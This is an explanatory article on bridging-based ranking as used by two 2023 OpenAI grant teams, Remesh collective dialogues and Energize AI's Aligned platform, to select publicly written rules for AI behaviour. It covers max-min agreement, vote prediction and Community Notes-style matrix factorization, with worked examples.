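# Bridging-based ranking of AI policies in Remesh collective dialogues and Energize AI's Aligned platform

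## The 2023 OpenAI grants and the choice among public statements

Bridging-based ranking orders statements by their support across groups that usually disagree, rather than by their total support. Researchers first proposed it for social media feeds. In 2023, two teams with grants from OpenAI used it to pick out statements that might become rules for how AI systems should behave. Members of the public wrote the statements and voted on them. The Collective Dialogues team used Remesh, an online platform for discussions among hundreds or thousands of people. Energize AI, a team of three, built its own platform, Aligned. In both methods, members of a small group may care a great deal about a rule but be too few to change its score.

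### The grant programme

OpenAI's nonprofit organisation opened the programme on 25 May 2023 with a post, *Democratic inputs to AI*, offering ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in "setting up a democratic process for deciding what rules AI systems should follow". Each team had to build a prototype, try it on at least 500 people, publish its findings by 20 October and release its code under an open-source licence, all in about three months.

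The suggested questions all concerned how models should behave. They included when an assistant should give medical, financial or legal advice, how it should answer questions about the views of public figures, and how far it should adapt to a user's tastes. OpenAI asked teams to prefer questions that a simple yes or no could not settle. People answer such questions in sentences, so someone has to sort the responses instead of just counting votes.

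The experiments were "not (at least for now) intended to be binding for decisions", and OpenAI was more interested in better methods of getting answers than in the specific answers. One of its criteria for judging applications was "Empowerment of Minority Opinions", which meant that unpopular views should be heard and that smaller groups should have some influence over matters of significant concern to them.

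OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries, and a committee of its employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose ten. It published its lessons in *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) on 16 January 2024. The projects varied widely. Those in OpenAI's code repository (2023) include a collection of precedents modelled on case law, video calls with an AI facilitator, and a platform that returns value to African artists whose work helps to train models. According to OpenAI, three teams designed their processes to find proposals with strong support across polarized groups: Collective Dialogues, Energize AI and Recursive Public, a joint project of the Taiwanese consultation initiative vTaiwan and the British policy institute Chatham House.

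After the grants, OpenAI formed a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for gathering public input and encoding it in its models. The company later collected the views of more than 1,000 people worldwide on its Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the resulting changes, deferred others and set aside the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. However, the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) states that AI companies have clearly explored such democratic methods but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted them. The two accounts are compatible if the public's role is to advise and the company makes the decision.

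### Thousands of statements, few votes on each

Three months before the launch, Aviv Ovadya, then a researcher at Harvard, had described the general form of these exercises in *'Generative CI' through Collective Response Systems* (2023), which breaks the process into three steps. Suppose a city asks 5,000 residents to name the most important challenge in education. First, everyone may write a short answer. Next, everyone judges some of the other answers, usually by agreeing or disagreeing. Finally, the system condenses the votes into a few answers that are supposed to represent the group. A collective dialogue is a moderated online exchange that builds on this pattern. Many participants answer open questions in text and vote on one another's answers, and the results of one question can shape the next.

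The middle step produces too many responses for every participant to vote on each one. The Collective Dialogues team ran its process three times with American participants, once each on medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccine information. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) report in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* that each run involved more than 1,500 people, about 5,000 written responses and nearly 100,000 votes. If 300 people each answer a single question and all of them vote on every answer, that question alone takes 300 × 300 = 90,000 votes, and each run asked many questions. In practice, each participant votes on a small fraction of the responses, so most of the table of votes stays empty.

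Remesh fills the gaps by elicitation inference, which means predicting how each participant would vote on statements they never saw. Its main model combines a language model with a statistical model of hidden patterns in who agrees with what. A table of *n* participants' votes on *n* statements has *n*² cells, but *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) cites evidence that a number of votes proportional to *n* is probably enough to approximate it. Each person would then cast the same modest number of votes however large the exercise became. This argument assumes that the prediction runs over a single table. The percentages used in a ranking are therefore partly predictions, and those for small groups rest on fewer actual votes.

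Someone then has to choose among the responses. In Konya and colleagues' process, software takes the top-ranked responses to each question, GPT-4 turns them into draft clauses, and the organisers select among the drafts. Experts and a second panel of the public then revise the text, so an overlooked view could still be added. But a statement that ranks low in the first dialogue contributes nothing to the first draft, so much depends on how the "best" response is defined. Ovadya deliberately left that open. It could be the response with the most approval or the one with the most support across divides.

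### The trouble with counting approvals

The obvious way to choose among statements is yes-or-no approval, which scores each statement by the share of participants who agree with it.

In an invented case, 600 of 1,000 participants belong to one party and 400 to another. One proposed rule wins 570 votes in the larger party and 40 in the smaller, or 610 in all. A rival wins 348 and 232, or 580 in all. Ranking by total votes puts the first rule ahead, although nine in ten members of the smaller party do not agree with it. The second has 58% support in both parties, and any ranking based on support within each party will put it ahead. The larger party's advantage under a total count grows when the organisers want ten rules instead of one, because the same 600 people can vote alike on every statement and fill all ten places.

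Konya and colleagues approached the problem from peacemaking. They write that public will contains views that directly conflict, so a policy has to reflect some of them and not others. Mediators deal with this by looking first for points that all the parties can accept, and the team wanted to automate that search. OpenAI's lessons support this approach, since majority voting in the team's sessions gave results that a small group of participants strongly opposed. But when no consensus exists and a decision must still be made, Konya and colleagues name a simple approval count as one possible replacement for their bridging score.

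### From social media feeds to rules for AI

The main early statement of the idea is *Bridging-Based Ranking* (Ovadya, 2022), a report published in May of that year for Harvard's Belfer Center. It is about recommender systems, the software that decides which posts a user sees. Most large platforms rank posts by the engagement they expect, such as clicks, comments and time spent. Ovadya argues that because divisive and sensational material attracts attention, this ranking rewards it with more, which gives politicians and journalists who need an audience an incentive to produce it. In his view, sorting posts by date does not solve the problem, because it rewards whoever posts most. He proposes rewarding content that leads to positive interactions across diverse audiences, including on divisive topics.

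He admitted that he knew of no perfect public example but offered three partial ones: Birdwatch, the Twitter feature now known as Community Notes, which lets users add context to misleading posts; Polis, an open-source public consultation tool that had been used in Taiwanese policy-making; and Remesh, which the United Nations had used in Libya. Polis and Remesh were already used to gather public opinion, so it was a small step to extend the approach from feeds to rules for AI.

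Ovadya then generalised the proposal with Luke Thorburn of King's College London. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) observe that a feed and a consultation both consist of people, items, and some record of how each person responds to each item. The items are posts in a feed and statements in a consultation, where the record consists of votes. The pattern to look for in either is "diverse approval", which occurs when people who would normally disagree with an item's author approve of the item. They warn against confusing this with majority approval, because a majority can come entirely from one side.

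The argument from incentives is much weaker here than it is for social media feeds, because someone who writes two sentences in a one-off dialogue has no following to build. The remaining argument is that support from several sides justifies a common rule better than a large total does. A low ranking may also remove a statement from the policy altogether, whereas people can still find a demoted post outside the feed.

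Critics doubted even the use of bridging in feeds. Clyde (2022) responded to an earlier version of the proposal in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*. Ovadya conceded that a heavy-handed system might stifle the democratic process or hamper necessary activism, and hoped that clear metrics under democratic control would prevent this. The objection most relevant to small groups comes from two proponents, Ovadya and Thorburn, who point out that people on the left and right may share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority, and that this prejudice would then count as a bridge. They suggest that some uses may need further constraints on what the ranking can favour.

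Ovadya's connection with the grants is partly personal. Konya and colleagues list him as a co-author who "advised on process design and implementation", and OpenAI thanked him in both its launch post and its lessons. The grantee he is documented as advising is the Collective Dialogues team. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's biographical page *Aviv Ovadya*, he has supported both Meta and OpenAI in piloting approaches of this kind. Energize AI is linked to bridging through Community Notes, whose model gives credit to notes that raters with differing viewpoints find helpful. OpenAI describes Aligned as using a "community notes" algorithm.

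### Which groups, and how strongly they feel

To identify statements that bridge a divide, organisers must first decide how to group participants. One option is to use demographic segments, which are defined in advance by a trait such as age, religion or political party. The Collective Dialogues team used segments to score responses. The other option is to use opinion clusters, which software identifies from the votes by grouping participants who vote alike. These clusters may cut across every demographic line. Polis sorts participants into between two and five of them.

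Both ways of grouping people can fail. Segments based on age or party can miss the real disagreement if it has little to do with either. Clusters can pick up a harmless difference, and Ovadya and Thorburn ask how software can tell a deep political divide from the difference between librarians and people who like fishing.

A yes-or-no vote does not record intensity, or how much a participant cares about a statement. Someone with a faint preference and someone who sees the issue as a matter of conscience each add one vote. Remesh also asks participants which of two responses they prefer, but this gives an order of preference and shows little about how strong those preferences are. Among the grantees, the Inclusive.AI team tried to measure intensity directly. According to OpenAI, participants received voting tokens that they could distribute over many statements, putting more on those that mattered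 most to them.

### Three kinds of small group

The phrase "small group" covers cases that a ranking may treat quite differently. Suppose again that there are 1,000 participants, with 60 in the small group.

If the 60 are a demographic minority, they share a trait, such as membership of a small religion, though they need not agree about anything. Organisers can identify them beforehand by asking, but the group affects a segment-based score only if it has its own segment. In their final evaluations, Konya and colleagues drew the segments so that each held at least 100 participants, which for race left White, Black and Other. Asian participants made up about 6% of the sample and Hispanic participants about 7%, and neither group had a separate figure.

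An opinion minority is a group of people who share a view, and it may be concentrated in one segment. Say that 60 participants object to a proposed rule, everyone else agrees with it, and all 60 objectors belong to a religious segment of 120 people. Agreement is then 94% overall but 50% in that segment, a gap that anyone who looks at the figures by religion will notice.

If the same 60 objectors are instead spread evenly, making up 6% of every age group, religion and party, agreement is 94% overall and in every segment. No demographic breakdown, however fine, will then show that they exist as a group. Only their pattern of votes across many statements could reveal them. The participants who told the Collective Dialogues team that restrictions on AI answers were wrong "no matter what" were an opinion minority. How well a score by segments can detect them depends heavily on whether they were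 concentrated in certain segments or spread evenly.

The categories overlap. A demographic minority whose members all vote the same way is also a concentrated opinion minority, and any of these groups may feel strongly or weakly about an issue. Each group can lose if the process adopts a rule it opposes, or if the process passes over a rule it proposed that had little support outside the group. A veto would help only in the first case, but OpenAI's criterion about influence over matters of significant concern seems to apply to both.

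## The view that a rule needs support in every demographic group

The Collective Dialogues team designed its process to find rules that no large part of the public rejects. Konya and colleagues modeled it on peace negotiations, which start with common ground. Final agreements often add trade-offs between the sides, but points that everyone accepts can make the harder questions manageable. The team argues that a company writing rules for an AI assistant should start with common ground too, because its rules also apply to people who disagree with one another.

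Another premise of the argument is that agreement among people who know little about an issue is a poor guide to policy. Citizens' assemblies teach a panel of ordinary people about a subject and have them discuss it, but an assembly can take months and cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. A collective dialogue is supposed to give some of the same benefit within hours or days, for thousands of dollars. The team therefore wants to find informed consensus, which may differ from the results of an opinion poll.

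The comparison with peace talks is weaker in one respect, because people aged 35 to 44, unlike the parties to a negotiation, have no representatives who can refuse an offer or accept an unwelcome clause in return for a welcome one. The process includes the mediators' search for common ground but not the bargaining that follows it. A small group that badly wants one particular rule might have gained more from bargaining.

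### The five steps

Each run took about two weeks and cost around $10,000 in recruitment. It began with a live dialogue among 250 to 300 Americans. The team recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, in proportions close to the census. Participants answered questions about their age, religion, political party and other demographics, then received a short lesson on AI assistants and the issue at hand. They responded to prompts that involved comparing experiences and weighing trade-offs before the moderator asked what the assistant should do. Only the answers to these last prompts went into the ranking.

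In the second step, the organisers used the ranking and GPT-4's drafts to assemble an initial policy. Experts recruited through the organisers' own contacts, including doctors, AI policy specialists and United Nations staff, then revised it. For example, the first draft on medical advice referred to "trusted sources" without defining them, and a doctor suggested ranking sources by reliability, from the guidelines of medical societies at the top to individual opinion at the bottom. The organisers added this as a new clause. It had not come from a top-ranked public statement, although the public could comment and vote on it later.

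The fourth step was another dialogue with 250 to 300 people, who reviewed the policy section by section and said what worried them. The organisers could then adjust the text to meet the concerns of people who did not support it. They also collected the most widely accepted reasons for and against the policy in a short "citizens' statement". Finally, 1,000 people read the policy and this statement, then voted on each clause and on the whole policy. GPT-4 also compared the clauses with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In all three trials, support for the whole policy was at least 70% in every demographic segment the team measured.

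The team uses the bridging score to select material only in the second step. In the last step, it uses the same calculation to report how well the finished policy did.

### Predicting the missing votes

After answering a prompt on Remesh, participants vote on whether they agree with individual answers and pick the better answer from pairs. The percentages in the results describe agreement, but the software uses both kinds of response to predict the votes that participants didn't cast.

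Bilich, Masood and colleagues (2023), in *Faster Peace via Inclusivity*, describe an early version of this elicitation inference, which they had first presented at a workshop in 2019. The model gives each participant *p* and each answer *q* an unknown number $m_{pq}$, which stands for how much the participant likes the answer. The probability that the participant agrees with it is

$$\sigma(m_{pq} + t_p),$$

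where $t_p$ is the participant's general readiness to agree with things and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability that the participant prefers answer *q* to answer *k* is

$$\sigma(m_{pq} - m_{pk}).$$

People's readiness to agree does not affect the second expression, so pair choices help separate that readiness from what people like.

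The model has to predict most participants' agreement with most answers, because each person votes on only a few. Bilich and colleagues tested it on about 110 crowdworkers, who together gave an average of 136 answers to each question. A table with a row for each participant and a column for each answer would have nearly 15,000 cells per question. The participants filled about 1,500 of them with agreement votes and made a similar number of choices between pairs of answers. To fill in the rest, the model assumes that a few underlying patterns explain most of the table. If people who like two particular answers nearly always like a third, the model will predict high agreement with the third for someone who liked the first two but never saw it.

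This works badly for an answer that hardly anyone has voted on. Konya, Qiu and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem in *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment* with a model called STUMP. Like Remesh's main model in 2023, STUMP adds a language model to the statistical one. The language model represents the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers, so that votes on one answer also inform the predictions for answers with similar meanings.

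In Bilich and colleagues' test, once each participant had supplied about 15 votes or choices, the predictions matched 70–80% of the agreement votes that the researchers had held back. More data brought little improvement. Many individual errors cancel out in an average, and the model's estimated uncertainty about agreement across all participants was only 1.5 percentage points (one standard deviation). Errors cancel out less in an average over a small segment, so its uncertainty would be larger.

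The software calculates a figure for each segment by combining the completed table of votes with the participants' demographic answers, as Remesh's *The world’s first collective dialogue system* explains.

### Scoring by the least supportive segment

Konya and colleagues rank the statements by max-min bridging agreement. If $a_{ij}$ is the share of segment *j* that agrees with statement *i*, and there are *N* segments, the score of the statement is

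$$b_i = \min(a_{i1}, a_{i2}, \dots, a_{iN}).$$

A statement with 80% agreement among Democrats, 75% among independents and 45% among Republicans scores 45%. Raising agreement among Democrats to 100% would not change the score, which improves only if more people agree in the segment that likes the statement least. Each participant belongs to several segments, based on age, gender, religion and so on, and the score is the lowest agreement rate across all segments.

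The team compares the score to the philosopher John Rawls's principle of judging a society by the position of its worst-off members, with segments in place of individuals. The comparison is loose because the score measures approval of a statement, not how well people live, so the segment that agrees least may be large and well off. Within each segment, the method still measures the share of people who agree, so a statement can score 60% even if four in ten people in every segment reject it.

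In a dialogue on vaccines, 273 participants said how an assistant should answer when there is no medical consensus. A results screen lists eleven answers, each with an estimated 55% agreement overall, and breaks the figures down by three age bands, two religious categories and two genders. The lowest agreement across these seven segments ranges from 46% to 51%, so the score has to separate answers that differ by five percentage points at most. Four answers tie at 51%. One of them would have the assistant say that there is a debate and set out the arguments, while another would have it avoid the topic and leave it to professionals. A policy cannot contain both rules, and the score cannot be used to choose between them.

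The 2023 ranking had no pass mark. For each prompt, the software took the highest-scoring answers, however low their scores, so even a prompt that divided everyone produced top-ranked answers. The final vote measured support but did not remove clauses that fell below a set level. Largely the same team added a pass mark a year later in *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024). They asked about 600 Americans and seven mental health experts what an assistant's answers on mental health should achieve. They again used the minimum to choose statements for the first draft, but after the last vote they kept an objective only if it had more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in its least supportive segment. A process with such a pass mark can show that the public agrees on little, which a ranking alone cannot do.

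### From a statement to a clause

People answer in their own words, and few of their answers would work as policy. GPT-4 therefore summarises the ideas in the top-ranked answers to each prompt, then writes clauses from the summary, the answers and two sample clauses that the team supplied as models of good drafting. One sample tells the assistant to help users engage with politics and not to persuade them of a viewpoint. The samples may also influence what the new clauses say.

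The software next looks for the single top-ranked answer that best supports each clause. GPT-4 judges how far the clause follows from that answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, which Konya and colleagues call entailment. The justification score is

justification = entailment × bridging agreement.

In the team's example, the clause tells the assistant to provide links to reputable medical sources and peer-reviewed studies. The supporting answer has a bridging agreement of 0.6, and GPT-4 puts the entailment at 0.8, so the clause scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. No participant had yet seen the clause, so 0.48 is not the share of people who support it. Participants had voted on the supporting answer, which says that when users clearly intend to make a health decision, the assistant should prioritise reputable sources and stress the need to consult a professional. The clause drops that condition and adds the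 links and the studies, and the entailment of 0.8 is GPT-4's estimate of how much these differences matter.

Multiplying the two numbers can also reverse the order that the bridging score produced. A clause with an entailment of 0.95 and a supporting answer at 0.55 scores 0.52. It moves ahead of the example because it is closer to the wording of its supporting answer, even though that answer has less support in the weakest segment.

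The organisers then receive all the clauses, usually 30 to 40, in order of justification and each with its supporting answer. They choose between 7 and 15 that are "diverse, coherent, and well-justified by the evidence". They can pass over a high-scoring clause that repeats another and include a lower-scoring one that covers something the others miss. A small group's concerns could therefore be included despite a low score, but only at the organisers' discretion. Konya and colleagues list this reliance on the organisers as a limitation, since biased or ignorant facilitators could damage the legitimacy of the process. They suggest stricter written procedures, more automation, and openness about each decision.

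### What the minimum ignores, and a more general formula

In an appendix, the team criticises its own score, the minimum agreement across segments, because it ignores the size of the segments and depends only on the one that agrees least. If agreement is 40% in a segment with a tenth of the participants and 90% in all the others, the statement scores 40%, the same as if agreement had been 40% in every segment.

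Whether a score should ignore size depends on what the segments represent. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a later use of the method, in which about 120 people from three sides took part in a joint dialogue: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. The organisers expected unequal numbers and did not want to turn people away to even them out. Using the minimum gave each side equal influence on the result, however many of its members came. Ignoring size was an advantage there because the sides were real parties to a conflict and attendance was partly an accident. It is harder to justify for age bands in a sample that already mirrors the population, where a segment's size gives some indication of how many people a rule will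 affect.

For the cases in which the minimum is too blunt, Konya and colleagues propose a general formula. It is a weighted average of the segments' agreement rates:

$$R_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, a_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = e^{\alpha (b_i - a_{ij})}\, s_j^{\beta}.$$

Here $s_j$ is segment *j*'s share of the population and $b_i$ is still the lowest agreement in any segment. The parameter β controls how much a segment's size affects its weight. At β = 1 a segment counts in proportion to its size, and at β = 0 size has no effect, so only α can make the weights differ. The parameter α controls how much extra weight goes to the segments that agree least, with none at α = 0. As α grows, the weight of every segment above the minimum shrinks towards zero, leaving only the least supportive segment.

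In a hypothetical example, 600 participants belong to one party and 400 to another. One rule has 95% agreement in the larger party and 10% in the smaller, while a second rule has 58% in both. The first rule has higher agreement overall, 61% to 58%, despite having little support in the smaller party.

| Setting | What it gives | Rule with 95% and 10% | Rule with 58% and 58% |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0, β = 1 | Overall agreement | 61% | 58% |
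| α = 0, β = ½ | Weighting by the square root of segment size | 57% | 58% |
| α = 5, β = 0 | A soft version of max-min | 11% | 58% |
| α → ∞, β = 0 | Max-min bridging agreement | 10% | 58% |

The divisive rule leads only under overall agreement. Square-root weighting, which the team calls "quadratically apportioned", gives the smaller party 45% of the weight instead of 40%, and that is enough to change the winner here. The rival scores 58% in every row because weights don't change an average of equal numbers, so α and β matter only for statements on which the segments differ. The team also lists a setting with a moderate α and β = ½, which gives unhappy segments extra weight but still gives tiny segments less than large ones.

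The formula for the soft versions allows a rule's score to fall when support for the rule rises. With α = 5 and β = 0, suppose that agreement stays at 10% in the smaller party and rises from 50% to 95% in the larger one. The score falls from about 15% to 11%, because the larger party moves further from the minimum and loses weight, which outweighs its added support. This never happens with a plain average or the minimum, but anyone who adopts a setting in between would need to check for it.

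How the organisers divide the population also affects the result. Splitting a segment in two can lower a statement's max-min score but never raise it, because at least one half must agree no more than the whole did. Under square-root weighting, five age bands together carry more weight than two genders, although both sets cover the same people. The divisions don't affect overall agreement as long as each one covers everyone. Konya and colleagues note that the formula would also work with groups that software finds from the votes, and they regard the choice of metric as an open question whose answer may depend on the situation.

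The formula uses only agreement rates and segment sizes, so no setting can make it account for how much people care or whether a rule is useful or empty. After the Israeli–Palestinian dialogues, Konya and colleagues warned that it is usually easier to get agreement from all sides on abstract or bland statements than on specific ones, so scores based only on agreement may favour bland statements. They call for automatic measures of concreteness to use alongside the bridging score.

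### Small segments and wrong predictions

A minimum is more exposed to error than an average because one wrong figure can determine it. In the vaccine dialogue, the segments on the results screen had between 82 and 152 members. Even if everyone in the smallest segment had voted on an answer, the usual 95% margin of error for a result near 50% would be about 11 points in either direction, while the scores of the eleven answers fell within a 5-point range.

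The margin of error is much larger for smaller groups. Black participants made up 15% of the team's samples, which would be about 41 people in a dialogue of 273, with a margin of about 15 points. In Bilich and colleagues' test, each answer received agreement votes from only about a tenth of the participants. At that rate, about four of the 41 would have voted on a given answer, and the other 37 votes would be predictions. The team required at least 100 people per segment in the final vote, which limits the noise at that stage.

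Chance errors also tend to push the minimum down. If a rule has exactly 60% public support in each of 19 segments, the number in the team's final evaluation, and the sample has 100 people per segment, chance moves each figure by about 5 points up or down. The lowest of the 19 will then average about 51%, if the errors are independent. A second rule, with 75% support in 18 segments and 55% in the last, will usually have its lowest figure in that last segment, and its minimum will average about 55%. The second rule will therefore tend to rank higher, although its true minimum is lower. Evenly spread support, which the score is meant to reward, gives chance more opportunities to produce one low figure. Real segments share members, so their errors are partly linked and the effect is smaller than in this example.

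Prediction adds further errors, which can understate or overstate a segment's support. The software may wrongly predict that a segment dislikes a statement, which then drops in the ranking. Konya and colleagues acknowledged this danger in the Israeli–Palestinian project, especially when organisers divide people by many traits at once. A model can also miss a real objection. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two groups with opposite views on two proposals. A model that predicts 50% support everywhere is equally inaccurate for both groups, so an ordinary fairness check would not detect a problem, even though the predictions hide the conflict. The minimum support across groups, calculated from those predictions, would be 50% even for proposals that one of the groups rejects.

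Lequeu and colleagues hid some of the votes from 14 consultations on Polis, Remesh and the French platform Make.org, predicted them with several kinds of model, and compared the predictions with the real votes. Three of the consultations, two of them from Remesh, recorded demographic traits. For each statement in these three, they measured the gap between predicted and actual approval in the group where it was largest. Even for the best model on this measure, the gap averaged 21.7 percentage points. Models that predicted individual votes more accurately did not reliably have smaller gaps. Their version of STUMP offered the best compromise between accuracy and distortion, though they had to leave out the part that adapts to the context of a consultation.

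The 21.7-point figure probably overstates the error in a full set of results, because the researchers held back only 15% of the votes for the test. In a Remesh dialogue on campus protests, that comes to about 900 votes for 1,020 statements, so a group's "actual" approval of a statement could depend on very few people, and individual errors have little chance to cancel out. Still, the error would have to be much smaller to stop mattering for a ranking in which a few points separate the top statements from the rest. Organisers also have no reliable way to see how large the error is in their own data. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) lists the margin of error for results that include inferred votes as an unsolved problem.

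In the Israeli–Palestinian project, the team relied less on the predicted minimum when choosing statements. A statement could qualify by clearing a threshold on max-min agreement or by doing well on a second score, adapted from Community Notes, that does not use demographic segments. A low prediction for one subgroup could therefore no longer exclude a statement by itself. As in 2023, the process ended with a direct vote on the final text. Participants voted on every statement, so the published minimum of 84% across the three sides came from actual votes rather than inferred ones. Such a vote can show that the predictions overstated support for a statement, but a statement that both scores wrongly excluded never reaches the ballot.

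## The view that a rule should persuade people who usually disagree

Energize AI also looked for rules with support on both sides of a divide, but it did not define the sides in advance. Its software uses participants' ratings to identify who usually disagrees with whom, and a guideline scores well if people on both sides approve of it. The organisers don't have to guess whether age, religion or party matters, and the score doesn't require participants to reveal any of them.

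Bridging-based ranking suits a platform that anyone can join. Konya and colleagues matched their sample to the census, but the operators of an open website cannot choose who takes part. If a campaign sent in thousands of supporters, a count of approvals would overstate public support. A score that requires agreement between people with different viewpoints should be harder to change through turnout alone.

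### An open platform and a public constitution

Shaotran, Pesok and colleagues (2023) complain in *Aligned* that AI laboratories have often gathered public input behind closed doors. They propose a public platform that any laboratory could connect to, intended for today's leading models and eventually for superintelligence. The platform produces a constitution, a plain-text list of principles that developers use to train a model. In a method called Constitutional AI, an AI system judges a model's answers against the list, and the developers use those judgements as training feedback.

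Some evidence suggests that a list of principles written by the public can change a model's behavior. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes Collective Constitutional AI, a project involving the AI company Anthropic in which participants suggested principles and voted on them. A model trained on the resulting principles showed less social bias than one trained on a standard constitution. Aligned's list would have such an effect only if a developer were willing to use it. When OpenAI later drew on public input to revise its Model Spec, it concentrated on preferences that the crowd shared and said it was less likely to adopt changes to the rules with the highest authority.

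On Aligned, a participant proposes a guideline for how an AI system should behave. An AI model rewords the proposal, partly to remove partisan language, and other participants rate it. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI Grant Program Updates*, the team then tests whether guidelines are practical for steering a model, and the algorithm picks those with diverse support. These enter a public constitution, along with figures for their support. The team updates the constitution continuously and refines it with input from a wider community. Konya and colleagues' process also included a lesson on the issue and revision by experts, which the Weights & Biases report doesn't list among Aligned's steps.

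Energize AI presented the platform at a demonstration day for the grantees in September 2023. According to one attendee's notes, *Democratic Input to AI Demo Day* (2023), the team wanted the process to be simple, scalable and transparent, and considered a shared Google document too messy. The notes also record a question about whether a different AI model would have led to substantially different principles, and the answer that everything is open source. This lets outsiders investigate the question but doesn't settle it. The question matters because participants vote on the reworded text. Removing partisan language may help people judge a proposal by its content instead of by who seems to be behind it, but it may also blur the point its author cared about.

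The case for continuous updating is stronger. OpenAI reported that many of the grantees found that public opinion changed often, even from day to day, so a single vote can quickly go out of date. But OpenAI also wanted processes thorough enough to capture values that change slowly, and a list that follows every shift in the ratings may do this badly.

A list of accepted guidelines also omits whatever people could not agree on. *Living constitutions* (2026) suggests marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that lasting disagreement stays visible. A small group that lost a vote could then still point to a record of its objection. In the paper's computer simulation, the proposed process withstood bad faith from half of the citizens as long as three quarters of a separate deliberative body had good intentions. Aligned relies on its algorithm to protect against bad faith.

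### How Community Notes separates viewpoint from appeal

Contributors to Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, rate one another's notes. According to *Community Notes by X*, a rating of "not helpful" counts as 0, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "helpful" as 1. As on Remesh, most of the possible ratings are missing.

The algorithm uses matrix factorization, a statistical method that explains a table of ratings by a few hidden traits of raters and items. The same formula appears in the scoring notebook that Energize AI (2023) published for the grant, with guidelines in place of notes. The predicted rating of guideline *g* by participant *u* is

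$$\hat r_{ug} = \mu + i_u + i_g + f_u f_g.$$

The first term, μ, is a general level shared by all ratings. The rater's intercept, $i_u$, is higher for people who approve of more guidelines. The last term is the product of two factors that place the rater and the guideline on a hidden scale. It raises the predicted rating if the factors have the same sign and lowers it if their signs differ. The guideline's own intercept, $i_g$, is the part of its rating that remains after the model has accounted for the other three terms.

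The software infers the hidden scale from the ratings, without being told what the scale means or where anyone stands on it. It starts with guesses for all the unknowns, compares the predicted ratings with the real ones, and adjusts the guesses in small steps to reduce the squared errors. The resulting scale best explains who approves of what. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) says that this scale works as a measure of ideology in Community Notes.

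The intercept serves as the score because approval is weak evidence of wide appeal when participants' viewpoints can explain it. If left-wing participants like a left-wing guideline, the product of the factors accounts for most of their approval. If right-wing participants like it too, the product predicts that they will dislike it, so only a higher intercept can explain their ratings.

This reasoning is more persuasive for notes than for guidelines. A note makes a factual claim, so when people with opposite biases both find it helpful, a likely explanation is that it is accurate. Whether an assistant should refuse to discuss abortion is not a factual question. Agreement between opponents shows that both sides can accept a guideline about it, but is not similar evidence that the guideline is right.

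### A case with two camps

A simplified case shows what the intercept measures. Suppose that participants fall into two camps, with factors fixed at +1 and −1, that μ and the raters' intercepts are zero, and that the software only has to fit the ratings. The model then predicts a rating of $i_g + f_g$ in the first camp and $i_g - f_g$ in the second. For a guideline with average ratings of 0.9 and 0.1, the two equations are

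$$i_g + f_g = 0.9, \qquad i_g - f_g = 0.1.$$

Adding them gives $i_g = 0.5$, the midpoint of the two averages, and subtracting them gives $f_g = 0.4$, half the gap.

| Average rating in each camp | Intercept | Guideline's factor | Lower of the two averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 1.0 and 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The size of the camps does not affect a guideline's intercept, so turnout alone should not change its score. With 900 people in the first camp and 100 in the second, the divisive guideline in the top row still has an intercept of 0.5, even though its overall average is 0.82, well above the 0.7 of the guideline that both camps like equally.

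However, a midpoint is an average, so strong support in one camp can make up for weak support in the other. The guideline in the bottom row scores higher than the one in the middle row, even though only half of the second camp supports it. Max-min bridging agreement would rank them in the opposite order. The intercept gives no camp a veto, and every extra approval in either camp raises the score.

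The result also depends on where zero is placed on the hidden scale. The example placed it halfway between the camps. If the larger camp instead had a factor of 0 and the smaller one a factor of −2, an intercept of 0.9 and a guideline factor of 0.4 would fit the divisive guideline's ratings just as well, since 0.9 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.1. The score would then be 0.9, the larger camp's average. It is impossible to tell from the ratings alone which of these solutions is right.

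### Why the intercept carries the heavier penalty

The software chooses between such solutions with the help of penalties, which make large values costly. For every rating, Energize AI's notebook adds to the squared error

$$0.15\,(\mu^2 + i_u^2 + i_g^2) + 0.03\,(|f_u| + |f_g|),$$

and the software looks for the values with the lowest total. An intercept of 0.9 costs 0.15 × 0.81, or about 0.12, while an intercept of 0.5 costs about 0.04. The penalty on the intercept therefore favours the solution with zero between the camps. The penalty on the factors pulls the other way if the camps are unequal, because it is cheaper to keep a large camp near zero than a small one.

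The heavier penalty matters most when only one side has rated a guideline. Suppose that everyone who rated it has a factor of +1 and approved of it, with μ and the raters' intercepts again at zero. To fit these ratings, $i_g + f_g$ must be close to 1, but any split between the two terms fits equally well. With the notebook's penalties, the best solution is an intercept of 0.1 and a factor of about 0.89, so the model attributes nearly all of the approval to viewpoint. If both terms carried the same penalty of 0.15 on their squares, each would be about 0.47, and the guideline would have a respectable score even though no one from the other side had rated it. The notebook's penalties therefore make the model treat approval as partisan until people with the opposite viewpoint also approve.

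### What Energize AI's code adds

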